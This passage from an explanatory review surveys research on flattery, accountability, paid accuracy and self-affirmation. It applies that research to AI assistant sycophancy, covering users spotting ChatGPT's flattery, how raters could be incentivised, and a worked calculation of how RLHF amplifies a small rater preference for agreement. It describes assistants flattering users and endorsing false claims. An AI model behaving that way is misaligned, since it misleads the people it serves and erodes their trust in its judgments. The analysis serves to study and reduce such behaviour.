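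It is also unclear how well quick ratings predict behaviour. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* summarises the usual view that explicit attitudes predict deliberate actions and implicit attitudes predict spontaneous ones. The leaflet results don't fit this view well. People presumably deliberated when they said how likely they were to shop at the store, yet their quick ratings predicted the answer better.

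Even if implicit measures predict behaviour well, what they measure may not cause it. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of ways to change implicit measures and found no evidence that changes in those measures led to changes in behaviour. Most of the studies were about subjects other than flattery, such as prejudice. The coupon experiment is better evidence about flattery because people made a choice, though only of a coupon for an invented store.

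No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of the leaflet experiments. *Sincere praise and flattery* tested a related question, using faces on a screen that gave participants sincere praise, flattery or no praise. Participants recognised the flattery and thought it less reliable than the sincere praise. It still made them happier than no praise, and they preferred the flattering face to the one that gave no praise. They liked the sincere face best, although people who generally seek praise distinguished less between the two (r = −0.42).

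That study was small, with about 31 participants judging by its statistics, but people openly reported enjoying praise they had recognised as flattery. People can therefore fail to fully discount flattery even in their conscious opinions, and we don't need a second, hidden attitude to explain this.

### Praise from a computer that cannot mean it

The store had a reason to flatter its readers. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested praise with no motive behind it at all. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback:

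- praise that they believed was an assessment of their work
- the same sort of praise, after learning that it had nothing to do with their work
- neutral comments

The researchers measured participants' mood, how well they thought they had done, and their opinions of the computer and of working with it. People who knew the praise was meaningless still gave more positive answers than people who received neutral comments, and answered much like people who believed the praise.

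The effect on how well people thought they had done is the most surprising. A meaningless compliment might well cheer someone up, but if the computer was just as likely to praise bad work as good work, Bayes' rule implies that its praise should not have changed participants' opinions of their work. The researchers had told them the praise was uninformative, yet they don't seem to have discounted it much. Some may not have kept the warning in mind during the task.

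The experiment was too small to establish that meaningless praise works as well as credible praise. With about 14 people in each group, a comparison between two groups would detect a moderate true difference (d = 0.5) only about one time in four, so it could easily have missed an advantage of that size for credible praise.

Fogg and Nass thought that people automatically apply social habits to computers, even though they know computers aren't people. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, another of their experiments from 1997, found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

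Later research on flattering computers had mixed results. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarises an experiment by Johnson, Gardner and colleagues in which only people with a lot of computer experience reacted to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's, although one might expect experience to make people less susceptible to it.

In a 2008 experiment by Eun-Ju Lee, people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew could be wrong. Flattery improved their overall impression of the computer and their ratings of its performance, even though it also made them more suspicious of its answers and less willing to follow its suggestions.

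People may treat computers less socially than they once did. In the 1990s, Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to computers, rating a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated this experiment and found that people no longer did so. She suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is new to them. Her experiment tested politeness, so it doesn't show that people have become immune to flattery. The result also may not apply to AI assistants, which, unlike desktop computers, hold conversations.

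### Users who notice an assistant's flattery

An assistant can tailor its praise to what the user wrote, which makes the praise harder to dismiss than praise in a printed leaflet. Users may also fail to notice that the assistant is agreeing with them, as in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment on controversial topics.

Some users notice when an AI assistant flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised flattery by stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of every reply. Others tested for it. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for his startup, proposed ideas he knew were bad and found that it supported them anyway, so he could learn little from its support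 for his other ideas. Others asked the same question in different ways, pretended to be somebody else, or compared the answers with those of another assistant.

We can't tell from these posts what share of users notice flattery, because the researchers found them by searching for 73 words related to it. But people who notice it react in different ways. Using word lists, Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 9.5% expressed serious concerns. About 8% concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic, and 1.3% mentioned a loss of trust. These figures are rough, because word lists can misclassify sarcasm or miss unusual complaints.

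One user had learned to skip the compliments and go straight to the content, but he couldn't tell from his own experience whether the flattery still affected him. Chan and Sengupta's participants also dismissed the leaflet, and might have said it hadn't influenced them. Skipping the compliments also wouldn't protect him from flattery in the content itself, such as a favourable verdict on a weak plan.

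Another user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. When he realised that the praise was flattery, he lost all motivation and gave up. In his case, noticing the flattery did remove its effect on his belief, but he may have overcorrected. Learning that the praise was worthless gave him reason to return to whatever he had thought of the project before, but not to think it was bad.

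Other users knew that the assistant was being affirming and valued it for that. They included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or little support from others. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues take this as evidence that sycophancy can be therapeutic. The posts can't show this, because nobody compared these users with similar people whose assistant was warm but willing to disagree. Some of what they valued may have been kindness rather than sycophancy.

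Experiments have found that agreement can raise or lower trust. In Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants thought a sycophantic model was more capable, reliable and moral than a non-sycophantic one, though these effects were fairly small. Many participants may not have noticed the sycophancy, so the result doesn't show that trust survives once people recognise it.

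María Victoria Carro found the opposite in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024). Participants answered factual questions with help from either the standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic, and could then choose whether to keep using it. Those with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they relied on it less when they had the choice.

The difference in subject matter may explain the disagreement. Carro's questions had correct answers that participants could check, so an assistant that agreed with a mistake would look unreliable. In one of Cheng's experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. They had no way to check who had been in the right, and the model had heard only their side, so its agreement could easily seem like good judgment.

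Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted a very friendly assistant less when it agreed with them, because the combination seemed inauthentic. When the assistant was less friendly, agreement made it seem more authentic and raised trust. Users may spot flattery more easily when both tone and content seem designed to please them. If so, making an assistant sound more reserved without making it agree less often could make its sycophancy harder to notice.

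A finding that flattery made no difference overall could also be misleading, because opposing effects can cancel out. *When Flattery Backfires* studied AI agents that flatter customers on behalf of a brand. Flattery affected people's opinion of the brand and their intention to buy by changing how warm and how inauthentic the agent seemed. If, for example, the added warmth raised opinions of the brand by 0.3 points and the inauthenticity lowered them by 0.3, the average opinion would be the same as without flattery. Yet customers who noticed only the warmth would like the brand more, and those who noticed only the inauthenticity would like it less.

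Repeating Fogg and Nass's experiment with a current assistant would show more directly how people respond when they know that praise is insincere. Researchers could have an assistant praise every story it received and tell only half of the writers that it praised everything. They would then ask all of the writers how much they liked the assistant, whether they trusted its advice and how good they thought their own story was. If the informed writers liked the assistant as much as the others did but thought less highly of their stories, the warning would have reduced the effect of the praise on their opinion of their work without reducing its appeal.

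## Accountability and payment for accuracy as ways to reduce bias

Knowing that praise is insincere doesn't reliably stop it from influencing people. Two other approaches give them a reason to judge more carefully. One is *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others, and the other is payment for correct answers.

Having to explain a judgment might seem bound to improve it. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it don't help. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and set out when it does. The main conditions are:

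- People learn that they will have to justify their judgment before they form an opinion.
- They don't know what their audience thinks.
- The audience is well informed and wants an accurate answer.

In the interview, Tetlock added that people have to respect the audience. The conditions make sense if people prefer to think as little as they can get away with. Someone who knows what her audience thinks can just agree, and an uninformed audience will accept a shallow answer. If she has already made up her mind, she can put her effort into defending her opinion. But if she has no opinion yet and must answer to a well-informed audience whose views she doesn't know, the best preparation is to work out what objections people on each side might raise.

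In one of Tetlock's early experiments, participants considered the evidence in a murder trial. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, accountability helped only if participants heard about it before seeing the evidence.

### An experiment on four political issues

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, varied both the audience and the timing. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. They promised one group complete anonymity. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some knew nothing about the other participant's views, while others thought that person was a liberal or a conservative.

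Half of the participants wrote down their private thoughts about the issues before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. All of them knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves.

Two scorers then graded the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for *integrative complexity*, which is how far a person recognises different sides of an issue and connects them. A participant who wrote only that the death penalty was barbaric scored 1. One who was torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a participant also had to explain when one consideration should outweigh the other. Opinion scores in the table also run from 1 to 7, and higher scores are more liberal.

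| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People's thinking was most complex when they wrote their thoughts first and didn't know their audience's views. Even then, their average score of 2.05 was only about halfway between the scores for a one-sided answer and one that recognised two sides.

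Complex thinking can also be inaccurate, and there is no agreed answer on the death penalty to check opinions against. Other experiments that Tetlock and colleagues cite come closer to testing accuracy. In these, accountable people revised their first impressions more readily, were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave, and made more allowance for the pressures on other people.

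People who rated the policies first and expected a discussion with someone whose views they didn't know wrote simpler thoughts (1.39) than people who answered to nobody (1.64). They had known about the discussion before giving an opinion, so early notice wasn't enough to make their thinking more complex. They also needed a chance to think before committing themselves.

### Agreeing with the audience and defending a decision

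People who knew their audience's views and wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies moved towards those views, by 0.69 points for a liberal audience and 0.43 for a conservative one. People who rated the policies first didn't reliably move. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform as a quick way of avoiding thought, but in that case both groups should have moved equally. The researchers concluded that people had tried to see the issues as their future partner would, and had partly come round to that view. If that's right, telling people to think harder may not stop them from conforming, and they may not realise that they have conformed.

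*The social context of accountability*, a thesis on how people rate others' performance at work, studied 191 raters who expected a supervisor to review their ratings. Those who knew the supervisor's opinion followed it and became less accurate. Tetlock's account predicts that those who didn't know it would become more accurate, but they didn't. Hiding the supervisor's opinion seems only to have kept accuracy from falling.

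In *Do the Right Thing*, account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the colleagues they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

People who have already committed to a position tend to defend it more strongly when they are held accountable. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers could put more resources into a failing policy. The decision-makers increased their commitment most when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

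Some researchers recommend holding people accountable for how they reach a judgment instead of for how it turns out, but this also has a drawback. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, participants learned to make predictions from several clues. Those who had to account for their process followed the rules too closely, while those who had to account for their results strayed too far from them.

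### Being told to be fair and being told to consider the opposite

Accountability gives people a reason to be careful but not a method. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested whether people also need one. They argued that bias comes from overlooking other possibilities. If so, sincerely wanting to be fair wouldn't cure it.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people in total. One returned to the death-penalty studies, which people had rated more highly when the results matched their views. The other was about how people test a guess about a stranger's personality. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They prompted others to consider the opposite, for instance by asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the other conclusion.

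In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did, probably because people who favour their own side usually think they are already being fair. The instruction gives them nothing new to do. But if they ask themselves how they would have judged the opposite result, they may notice that they would have objected to a method they have just accepted.

The result doesn't rule out a role for people's wishes. A person could overlook the opposite possibility because she doesn't want it to be true, and still think of it when asked. But the result suggests that stronger motivation won't be enough when people have to find the flaws in something themselves.

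### Paying for correct answers

Supporters of an American president's party tend to report a better economy than his opponents do. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) cites a 1988 survey about the Reagan years. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans.

To find out whether people really believe such answers, Prior and colleagues ran experiments within two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency. In 2004, 618 people answered five questions about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and some earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people answered a similar set. A third earned $2 for each correct answer, a third read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could, and the rest received neither. Time limits made it hard to look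 up the answers.

The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in favor of the person's party, minus the percentage wrong in the other direction. Across both surveys, payment almost halved this bias, from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The table gives the 2008 results for questions that didn't mention the president.

| 2008 survey | Errors that suited the person's party | Correct | Errors that didn't | Bias (points) |
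|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

Prior and colleagues conclude that the appeal, which cost nothing, worked as well as money. That may be too strong because, given the uncertainty they report, the true bias under the two methods could differ by about 7 points in either direction. They also used one-sided significance tests. Under the usual two-sided test, the reduction in bias from payment across both surveys would still be significant, but neither reduction in the 2008 survey would be.

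The appeal also barely changed the share of correct answers. It seems to have reduced bias by replacing errors that suited people's own party with errors that didn't. Prior and colleagues note that people who try to be accurate can overcorrect. For example, a Democrat who suspects that her first guess was partisan might then guess too far the other way.

When the questions mentioned President Bush, the incentives had only about half as much effect, though this difference could be due to chance.

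In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) reached similar results with different questions and participants. Prior and colleagues report that paying for correct answers in these experiments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. The gap shrank further when Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting they didn't know.

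Payment had a smaller effect on how people judge news. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Paying for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more likely to judge true news from the opposing party as true (d = 0.47).

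The researchers also paid people to pick out the news that their political allies would like, and this made people's judgments less accurate. The effect of payment therefore depends on what people are paid to do.

### Whether payment changes beliefs or only answers

Suppose unemployment is low under a Republican president, and a survey asks three Democrats about it. Ana knows it is low but dislikes the president, so she says it is high. Ben doesn't know, so he guesses that it is high on the basis that the president is a Republican. Carla has read that it is high and believes it.

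Payment should make Ana tell the truth, and it may make Ben think of a better basis for his guess, but it gives Carla no reason to change her answer. Prior and colleagues call what Ana and Ben do *motivated responding*. They distinguish it from dismissing or ignoring unwelcome information, which may be how Carla formed her belief.

Their results suggest that many people are like Ana. Without incentives, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers. Incentives removed this difference but hardly changed the answers of people who knew little about politics. We would expect this if well-informed people had been holding back facts they knew. The experiments by Bullock and colleagues suggest that many people are also like Ben, because people who know the answer would gain nothing from a payment for "don't know".

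The bias that remains after payment isn't a precise measure of sincere belief. A dollar may be too little to make some people give up the pleasure of criticising the president, and others may be unable to think of a better way to guess. Payment can also hide beliefs, because someone who distrusts official statistics but knows what they say might give the official figure just to collect the money.

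Headlines are different because most people won't already know whether a given headline is true. Participants might reject one from the other party at a glance if they are unpaid, but stop to consider whether it is plausible if they are paid for accuracy. Payment would then lead them to form a new and better judgment, rather than reveal one they had kept to themselves.

The same distinction may explain why a simple appeal for accuracy reduced bias in the economic surveys, while telling people to be fair when judging research helped less than telling them to consider the opposite. Ana only has to report what she knows, but someone judging a study has to find its weaknesses and may miss them even if they are honest.

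### What this implies for people who rate AI responses

None of these experiments involved people rating AI responses, so what follows is inference. Whether payment changes raters' beliefs matters less for training an assistant, because the reward model learns only from the choices raters record. If a rater privately thinks the more critical of two replies is better, and payment makes her choose it, the preference data improve even if her beliefs stay the same.

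A paid worker might compare two replies to the writer's message about her short story, one that praises the story warmly and one that points out a hole in the plot. If the worker knows before reading them that her employer will review her choices, her accountability meets Lerner and Tetlock's condition about timing. Someone voting anonymously on a public website isn't accountable to anyone.

But the worker may well know what her employer wants. If the written instructions describe a good assistant as supportive, she can choose the warm reply without thinking much about the plot. The employer has to tell raters what counts as a good reply, but it could do so without suggesting which kind of reply its reviewers tend to prefer. For example, it could tell raters that feedback should identify the story's most serious problem.

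Some employers might ask raters to give reasons for their choices. A rater who chooses first and explains afterwards is in the same position as Tetlock's participants who rated the policies first. Among those participants, the ones who expected to justify themselves thought in simpler terms than the ones who didn't. This effect may be weaker for raters, who are less attached to a reply they read a minute ago than to their views on the death penalty. It would probably still be better to have raters list the strengths and faults of both replies before they choose.

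Checking raters against known answers is similar to paying them for correct ones. It suits questions of fact, such as whether a reply corrected a user's mistake about a historical date, but is harder to apply to feedback on a story. If every check concerns a fact, raters may also realise that nobody will check their other choices. To avoid this, an employer could plant a serious plot hole in a story and pair a warm reply that misses it with a plainer one that mentions it. Raters would then have a right answer to find in the kind of task where praise is most tempting.

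Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other is riskier. Suppose a rater is paid a bonus for matching another rater. She thinks the critical reply is better but expects 60% of the others to choose the warm one. She would then expect a 60% chance of the bonus if she chooses the warm reply and a 40% chance if she gives her real opinion. A slight preference for warmth among raters could therefore become a much larger one in the data. Rathje's experiments used a similar incentive when they rewarded people for predicting what their allies would like.

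It might also help to instruct raters to consider the opposite, because telling them to be objective gives them no method. A rater could ask whether she would think as highly of the reply if it had argued just as well for the other conclusion. For the writer's message, she could ask whether the reply would still seem good if the writer had sounded confident instead of discouraged.

A plain appeal for accuracy would be easy to add. In the 2008 survey, such an appeal changed the direction of people's errors more than the number of errors. That could still be useful, because errors in both directions partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, unlike a consistent preference for praise.

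Payment and accountability cannot give raters knowledge they lack. Incentives barely affected the answers of people who knew little about politics. A worker who has never studied medicine may likewise not notice that a reassuring reply recommends the wrong dose, even if she is offered a bonus for accuracy. Her employer would have to give her a reliable reference and time to consult it, or send the question to someone with medical training.

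## Self-affirmation as a way to reduce defensiveness

*Self-affirmation* means reflecting on a value or strength unrelated to a threat. Unlike payment and accountability, which give people a reason to judge more carefully, it should remove a reason to judge defensively. The social psychologist Claude Steele proposed the underlying theory in 1988, and *The Psychology of Self-Defense* (Sherman and Cohen, 2006) sets it out in detail.

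According to self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as good and competent on the whole. Criticism, failure and unwelcome evidence threaten that view, and people often respond by explaining the threat away. But because they are protecting an overall view, support in one area can make up for a threat in another. For example, a smoker who reads about lung cancer can keep his self-respect by doubting the research. If he has just been thinking about what a good father he is, he has less need to doubt it.

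In the usual exercise, participants rank a list of values and traits, such as creativity, athletics and a sense of humour. They then write for a few minutes about why their top choice matters to them and when it mattered most. A comparison group writes about why a value near the bottom of their list might matter to someone else. The researchers leave out any value connected with the threat.

People usually expect the conclusions they want, as discussed in the section on confirmation bias, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them doubt a study. The exercise helps separate them. Someone who doubts a study only because its conclusion seems improbable should doubt it just as much after writing about her sense of humour. If the exercise makes her less sceptical, some of her scepticism probably came from a wish to protect herself.

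### Arguments about the death penalty and abortion

In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) ran three experiments on people with strong political views. For the first, they recruited 47 students who firmly supported the death penalty and 25 who firmly opposed it. Half wrote about times when their most important trait or value had made them feel good about themselves, and the other half listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours.

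Each student then read an invented four-page report that attacked their own position. Supporters read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after they adopted the death penalty, and opponents read that the rates had fallen. Affirmed students responded more favourably to the report on a combined measure of their views on the researchers, deterrence and the death penalty. But their support for the death penalty itself changed about as much as the other students' did.

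In the second experiment, the researchers tried a stronger affirmation on 80 other students. All took a test of how well they read other people's expressions and gestures. The experimenter told half they had scored in the top 5% and told the others nothing. After reading the same reports, 62% of the praised students moved at least two points towards the opposing view on a seven-point scale, compared with 39% of the rest. With about 40 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 1 to 44 percentage points. Some students may also have wanted to please the experimenter who had praised them, although they sealed their answers in an envelope.

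In the third experiment, the 64 participants read a debate about abortion between two students and then did the writing exercise. The debate had strong arguments on both sides.

| What the researchers measured | Affirmed | Not affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty, writing exercise: movement towards the report (13-point scale) | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| Death penalty, praise: movement towards the report (7-point scale) | 1.93 | 1.25 |
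| Abortion: how much higher people rated the debater on their own side (9-point scale) | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Abortion: confidence in their own view after the debate (5 means no change) | 5.53 | 6.35 |

In the abortion experiment, affirmed people favoured their own side less, mainly because they rated its debater lower. This is evidence against the idea that affirmation just puts people in a good mood and makes them agreeable. Cohen and colleagues also found that people who felt better about themselves showed less bias (r = −0.31), while mood was only weakly related to bias (r = −0.12). With only 64 people, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

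People can become easier to persuade without judging better. Both death-penalty reports were fictional, and affirmation moved supporters and opponents towards opposite conclusions. The abortion result is more encouraging, because people looked harder at arguments they already liked.

### Health warnings

In *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self*, Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) gave 60 female students an article linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which it described as a precursor to breast cancer. The article was more threatening to the 28 women who drank coffee. After reading it, each woman completed a short questionnaire about either her most important or her least important value. She then rated on a nine-point scale how much she accepted the article's conclusions.

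Among women who hadn't affirmed an important value, coffee drinkers accepted the conclusions less than women who didn't drink coffee (4.2 against 6.2). Among women who had affirmed one, coffee drinkers accepted the conclusions more (7.2 against 5.8). These coffee drinkers also planned to cut down on caffeine much more than those who hadn't affirmed a value.

Affirmed coffee drinkers ended up more convinced than women with nothing at stake. If affirmation had only removed their defensiveness, the two groups should have been about equally convinced. The researchers also told them afterwards that the claim was unproven. The effect on coffee drinkers was very large for a ten-item questionnaire, with a d of about 2.2 based on the reported statistics, and chance probably exaggerated it.

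A meta-analysis of 144 tests, *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), found much smaller effects.

| Outcome | Tests | Participants | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 |

A d of 0.17 means the average person who has done a self-affirmation exercise accepts a warning more readily than about 57% of people who haven't. The true average effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.31.

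It is puzzling that affirmation has a larger effect on behaviour than on acceptance. If it changes behaviour by making people accept a warning, its effect should weaken at each step from acceptance to action. Affirmation may affect behaviour in some other way, such as by making people feel more capable. Selective publication could also explain the difference, since the tests of behaviour averaged about 59 people each, compared with 101 for acceptance, and small studies tend to be published only when they find a large effect.

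"Accepting" a warning can also mean either believing it or applying it to oneself. In *Self-affirmation and the biased processing of threatening health-risk information*, Harris and Napper (2005) studied young women who read about the link between alcohol and breast cancer. Among those at higher risk, affirmed women rated their own risk higher than unaffirmed women did and were more determined to drink less. But they were no more convinced of the link and did not rate the evidence as stronger. Affirmation seems to have made them more willing to apply the warning to themselves, without changing whether they believed it.

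Studies of criticism of people's abilities, which is closer to the writer's situation, have found similar results. Vohs and colleagues (2013) describe a 2001 study by Spencer and colleagues in which participants received bad results on an intelligence test. Participants who had affirmed a value wanted to compare themselves with people who had done better, while the others wanted to compare themselves with people who had done worse. A writer who has just heard that her dialogue is flat could learn more from reading a better writer than a worse one. In 2005, Sherman and Kim found that affirmation also reduced the self-serving bias.

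### Political experiments that found no effect

Researchers have had much less success extending Cohen's results to other political beliefs. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, combined 11 experiments by eight research teams. They had asked for unpublished studies of self-affirmation and politics, whatever the results, and included every one researchers offered. The experiments measured belief in conspiracy theories and disputed facts, dislike of the other party, and opinions of news sources.

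Lyons and colleagues put all the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for an extra benefit among the people whom affirmation should help most, such as strong partisans. The average extra benefit was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.006), and affirmation had no effect on participants overall either. On the same scale, the difference in attitude change in Cohen's experiment with the praised students would be about 0.11. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but it suggests that any general effect on political bias is far smaller than the early research implied.

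These experiments did not closely replicate Cohen's. In several, participants answered political questions without first reading anything that challenged their views, so they may not have felt threatened. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments that did present unwelcome information had similar results.

Lyons and colleagues note that the earlier positive findings came from small samples and that the kind of person who benefited varied from study to study. In one 2007 study, the comparison group had written about failing to live up to an important value, so the difference between the groups could have come from making that group feel worse rather than from making the self-affirmation group feel better.

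Affirmation also failed in a more direct test outside politics. In a large 2017 replication, Hanselman and colleagues used the same procedures in a setting where an earlier experiment had found benefits. They found no benefit, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect size above 0.10.

A small benefit for health warnings is plausible on this evidence. For political beliefs, there is little reason to expect a dependable one.

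### When affirmation should work

Supporters of the theory can reply that affirmation helps only people who feel threatened. The caffeine experiment fits this, since affirmation made no reliable difference to women who didn't drink coffee. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, which concerns public service announcements, adds that affirmation can't reduce a threat to something the person doesn't care about. It also doesn't help if the threatened area matters more to the person than the affirmed one. For example, being good at tennis may not console a novelist who cares most about her writing.

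These conditions are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. A researcher who finds no effect can say that the threat was too weak to need an affirmation or too strong for one to help. Lyons and colleagues recommend deliberately varying the threat, which they think none of the earlier political studies did. Researchers also rarely check whether the exercise worked, because asking people how they feel about themselves could itself affirm them.

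The exercise seems to work whether people do it before or after reading the evidence. Participants did it before reading about the death penalty, but after reading about caffeine or abortion. In all of these experiments, they did it before giving their verdict. The exercise may help less once someone has told an assistant that its criticism is wrong, just as people in the accountability experiments thought in simpler terms when they had committed themselves first.

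The effect of affirmation should also depend on the quality of the criticism. Most researchers have used strong arguments, so they couldn't tell whether affirmed people were more open-minded or only easier to persuade. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* points out that real health advice may strike people as unreasonable, in which case an open-minded reader might accept it less. But Sherman and colleagues (2009) cite research in which affirmation made people process information less thoroughly, and a study in which it made negotiators less open-minded. If affirmation makes readers careless, they should accept bad advice more readily. An experiment that paired affirmation with both strong and weak arguments could show which effect is larger.

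It is also unclear who benefits most from affirmation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people with low self-esteem might gain more because they have fewer good qualities in mind to fall back on. But they might gain less because they find it harder to recall such qualities or to believe praise. Swann's research on self-verification makes the second possibility a real concern when the affirmation is a compliment.

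### Affirming a person without agreeing with her

Suppose a writer is proud of her plot and an assistant finds a hole in it. The assistant could affirm her by asking about something else she values, such as her friendships, or it could agree with her that the plot holds together. Both might please her, but only agreeing takes a position on the plot.

Steele's theory predicts that the question about her friendships will make the criticism easier to accept. Agreeing with her about the plot could make it harder, because she would then be defending an opinion that someone had endorsed. Cohen and colleagues cite older research in which people with high self-esteem resisted persuasion more than others, presumably because they had more confidence in their beliefs. They argue that affirmation avoids this problem because it supports something other than the belief being challenged.

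Agreement is evidence, so it can strengthen a belief even in someone with no wish to protect herself. In the earlier calculation, agreement from one unfamiliar source cancelled out disagreement from another. Thinking about her friendships gives the writer no evidence about her plot, so it wouldn't offset the criticism in this way.

The evidence on affirming people in the same area as the threat is limited. *When bad things happen to good feedback* (1997) used a procedure in which people act against their own beliefs and then tend to justify what they did. Reminding them of the standard they had violated increased their need to justify themselves. For example, a person who has just argued for a policy she considers cruel may feel worse if someone tells her she is kind.

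This supports keeping affirmation away from the threatened area, but the 39-laboratory replication mentioned in the section on selective exposure casts some doubt on the procedure. The 1997 experiment also affirmed a standard instead of endorsing a judgment. Telling the writer that she is a careful plotter reminds her of a standard that the plot hole violates, whereas endorsing her judgment would mean telling her that the plot works, which denies the hole. The experiment therefore didn't test the prediction that endorsement entrenches a judgment, though the prediction is plausible.

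Many people soften criticism by praising another part of the same work, such as a writer's imagery before the hole in her plot. This falls somewhere between the two cases. The praise could reassure her about her writing in general, or it could remind her how much she wants to be good at it. None of these experiments shows which is more likely.

None of these studies had an AI assistant affirm users before correcting them, so we don't know whether the findings apply to assistants. *Leveraging Self-Affirmation to Improve Behavior Change*, a study of a mobile health app, comes somewhat closer. Participants did an affirmation exercise and then read a prepared document about the risks of eating too little fruit and vegetables. But reading a document is different from being told that something you have just said or written is wrong.

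A developer who wanted to try affirmation would probably do better to have the assistant ask about users' values than compliment them. Most of the experiments had people draw on their own values and memories, without outside praise. In the leaflet experiments on flattery, writing about a valued trait even made people like a flattering store less. Cohen did praise some students, but by giving them a flattering test result whatever their real score, which an assistant couldn't honestly do.

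Even a sincere question might not work as well outside the laboratory. Cohen and colleagues disguised their first experiment as a study of memory because people resist persuasion more when they know someone is trying to persuade them. A writer who asks about her plot and is asked about her friends in return may well suspect that bad news is coming.

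## What the psychology predicts for training ratings, and what rating data show

How much an assistant learns to flatter depends on both how much raters favour agreement and how strongly training acts on their choices.

### A worked example

Suppose each response has a score that stands for how much a rater likes it. The standard choice model, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function:

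chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers commonly build a reward model by using this formula to fit scores to raters' recorded choices.

Now suppose that a rater's score is the quality of a response, plus 0.8 if the response agrees with the user. The writer makes a false claim about what editors buy. One response corrects her and has a quality of 1.0. The other agrees with her and has a quality of 0.4, but the bonus raises its score to 1.2. It wins about 55% of comparisons, compared with 35% without the bonus.

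In the last stage of training, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting too far from how it answered before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse this stage in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). When there are only two possible responses, the solution they use reduces to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ penalty strength)

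With a penalty strength of 0.05, the exponent is 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁴, or about 55. An assistant that agreed with the false claim half the time before training would agree about 98% of the time afterwards. The table shows the same calculation for other bonuses.

| Bonus for agreeing | Raters choose the agreeing response | Assistant agrees after training |
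|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | Almost never |
| 0.5 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 98% |

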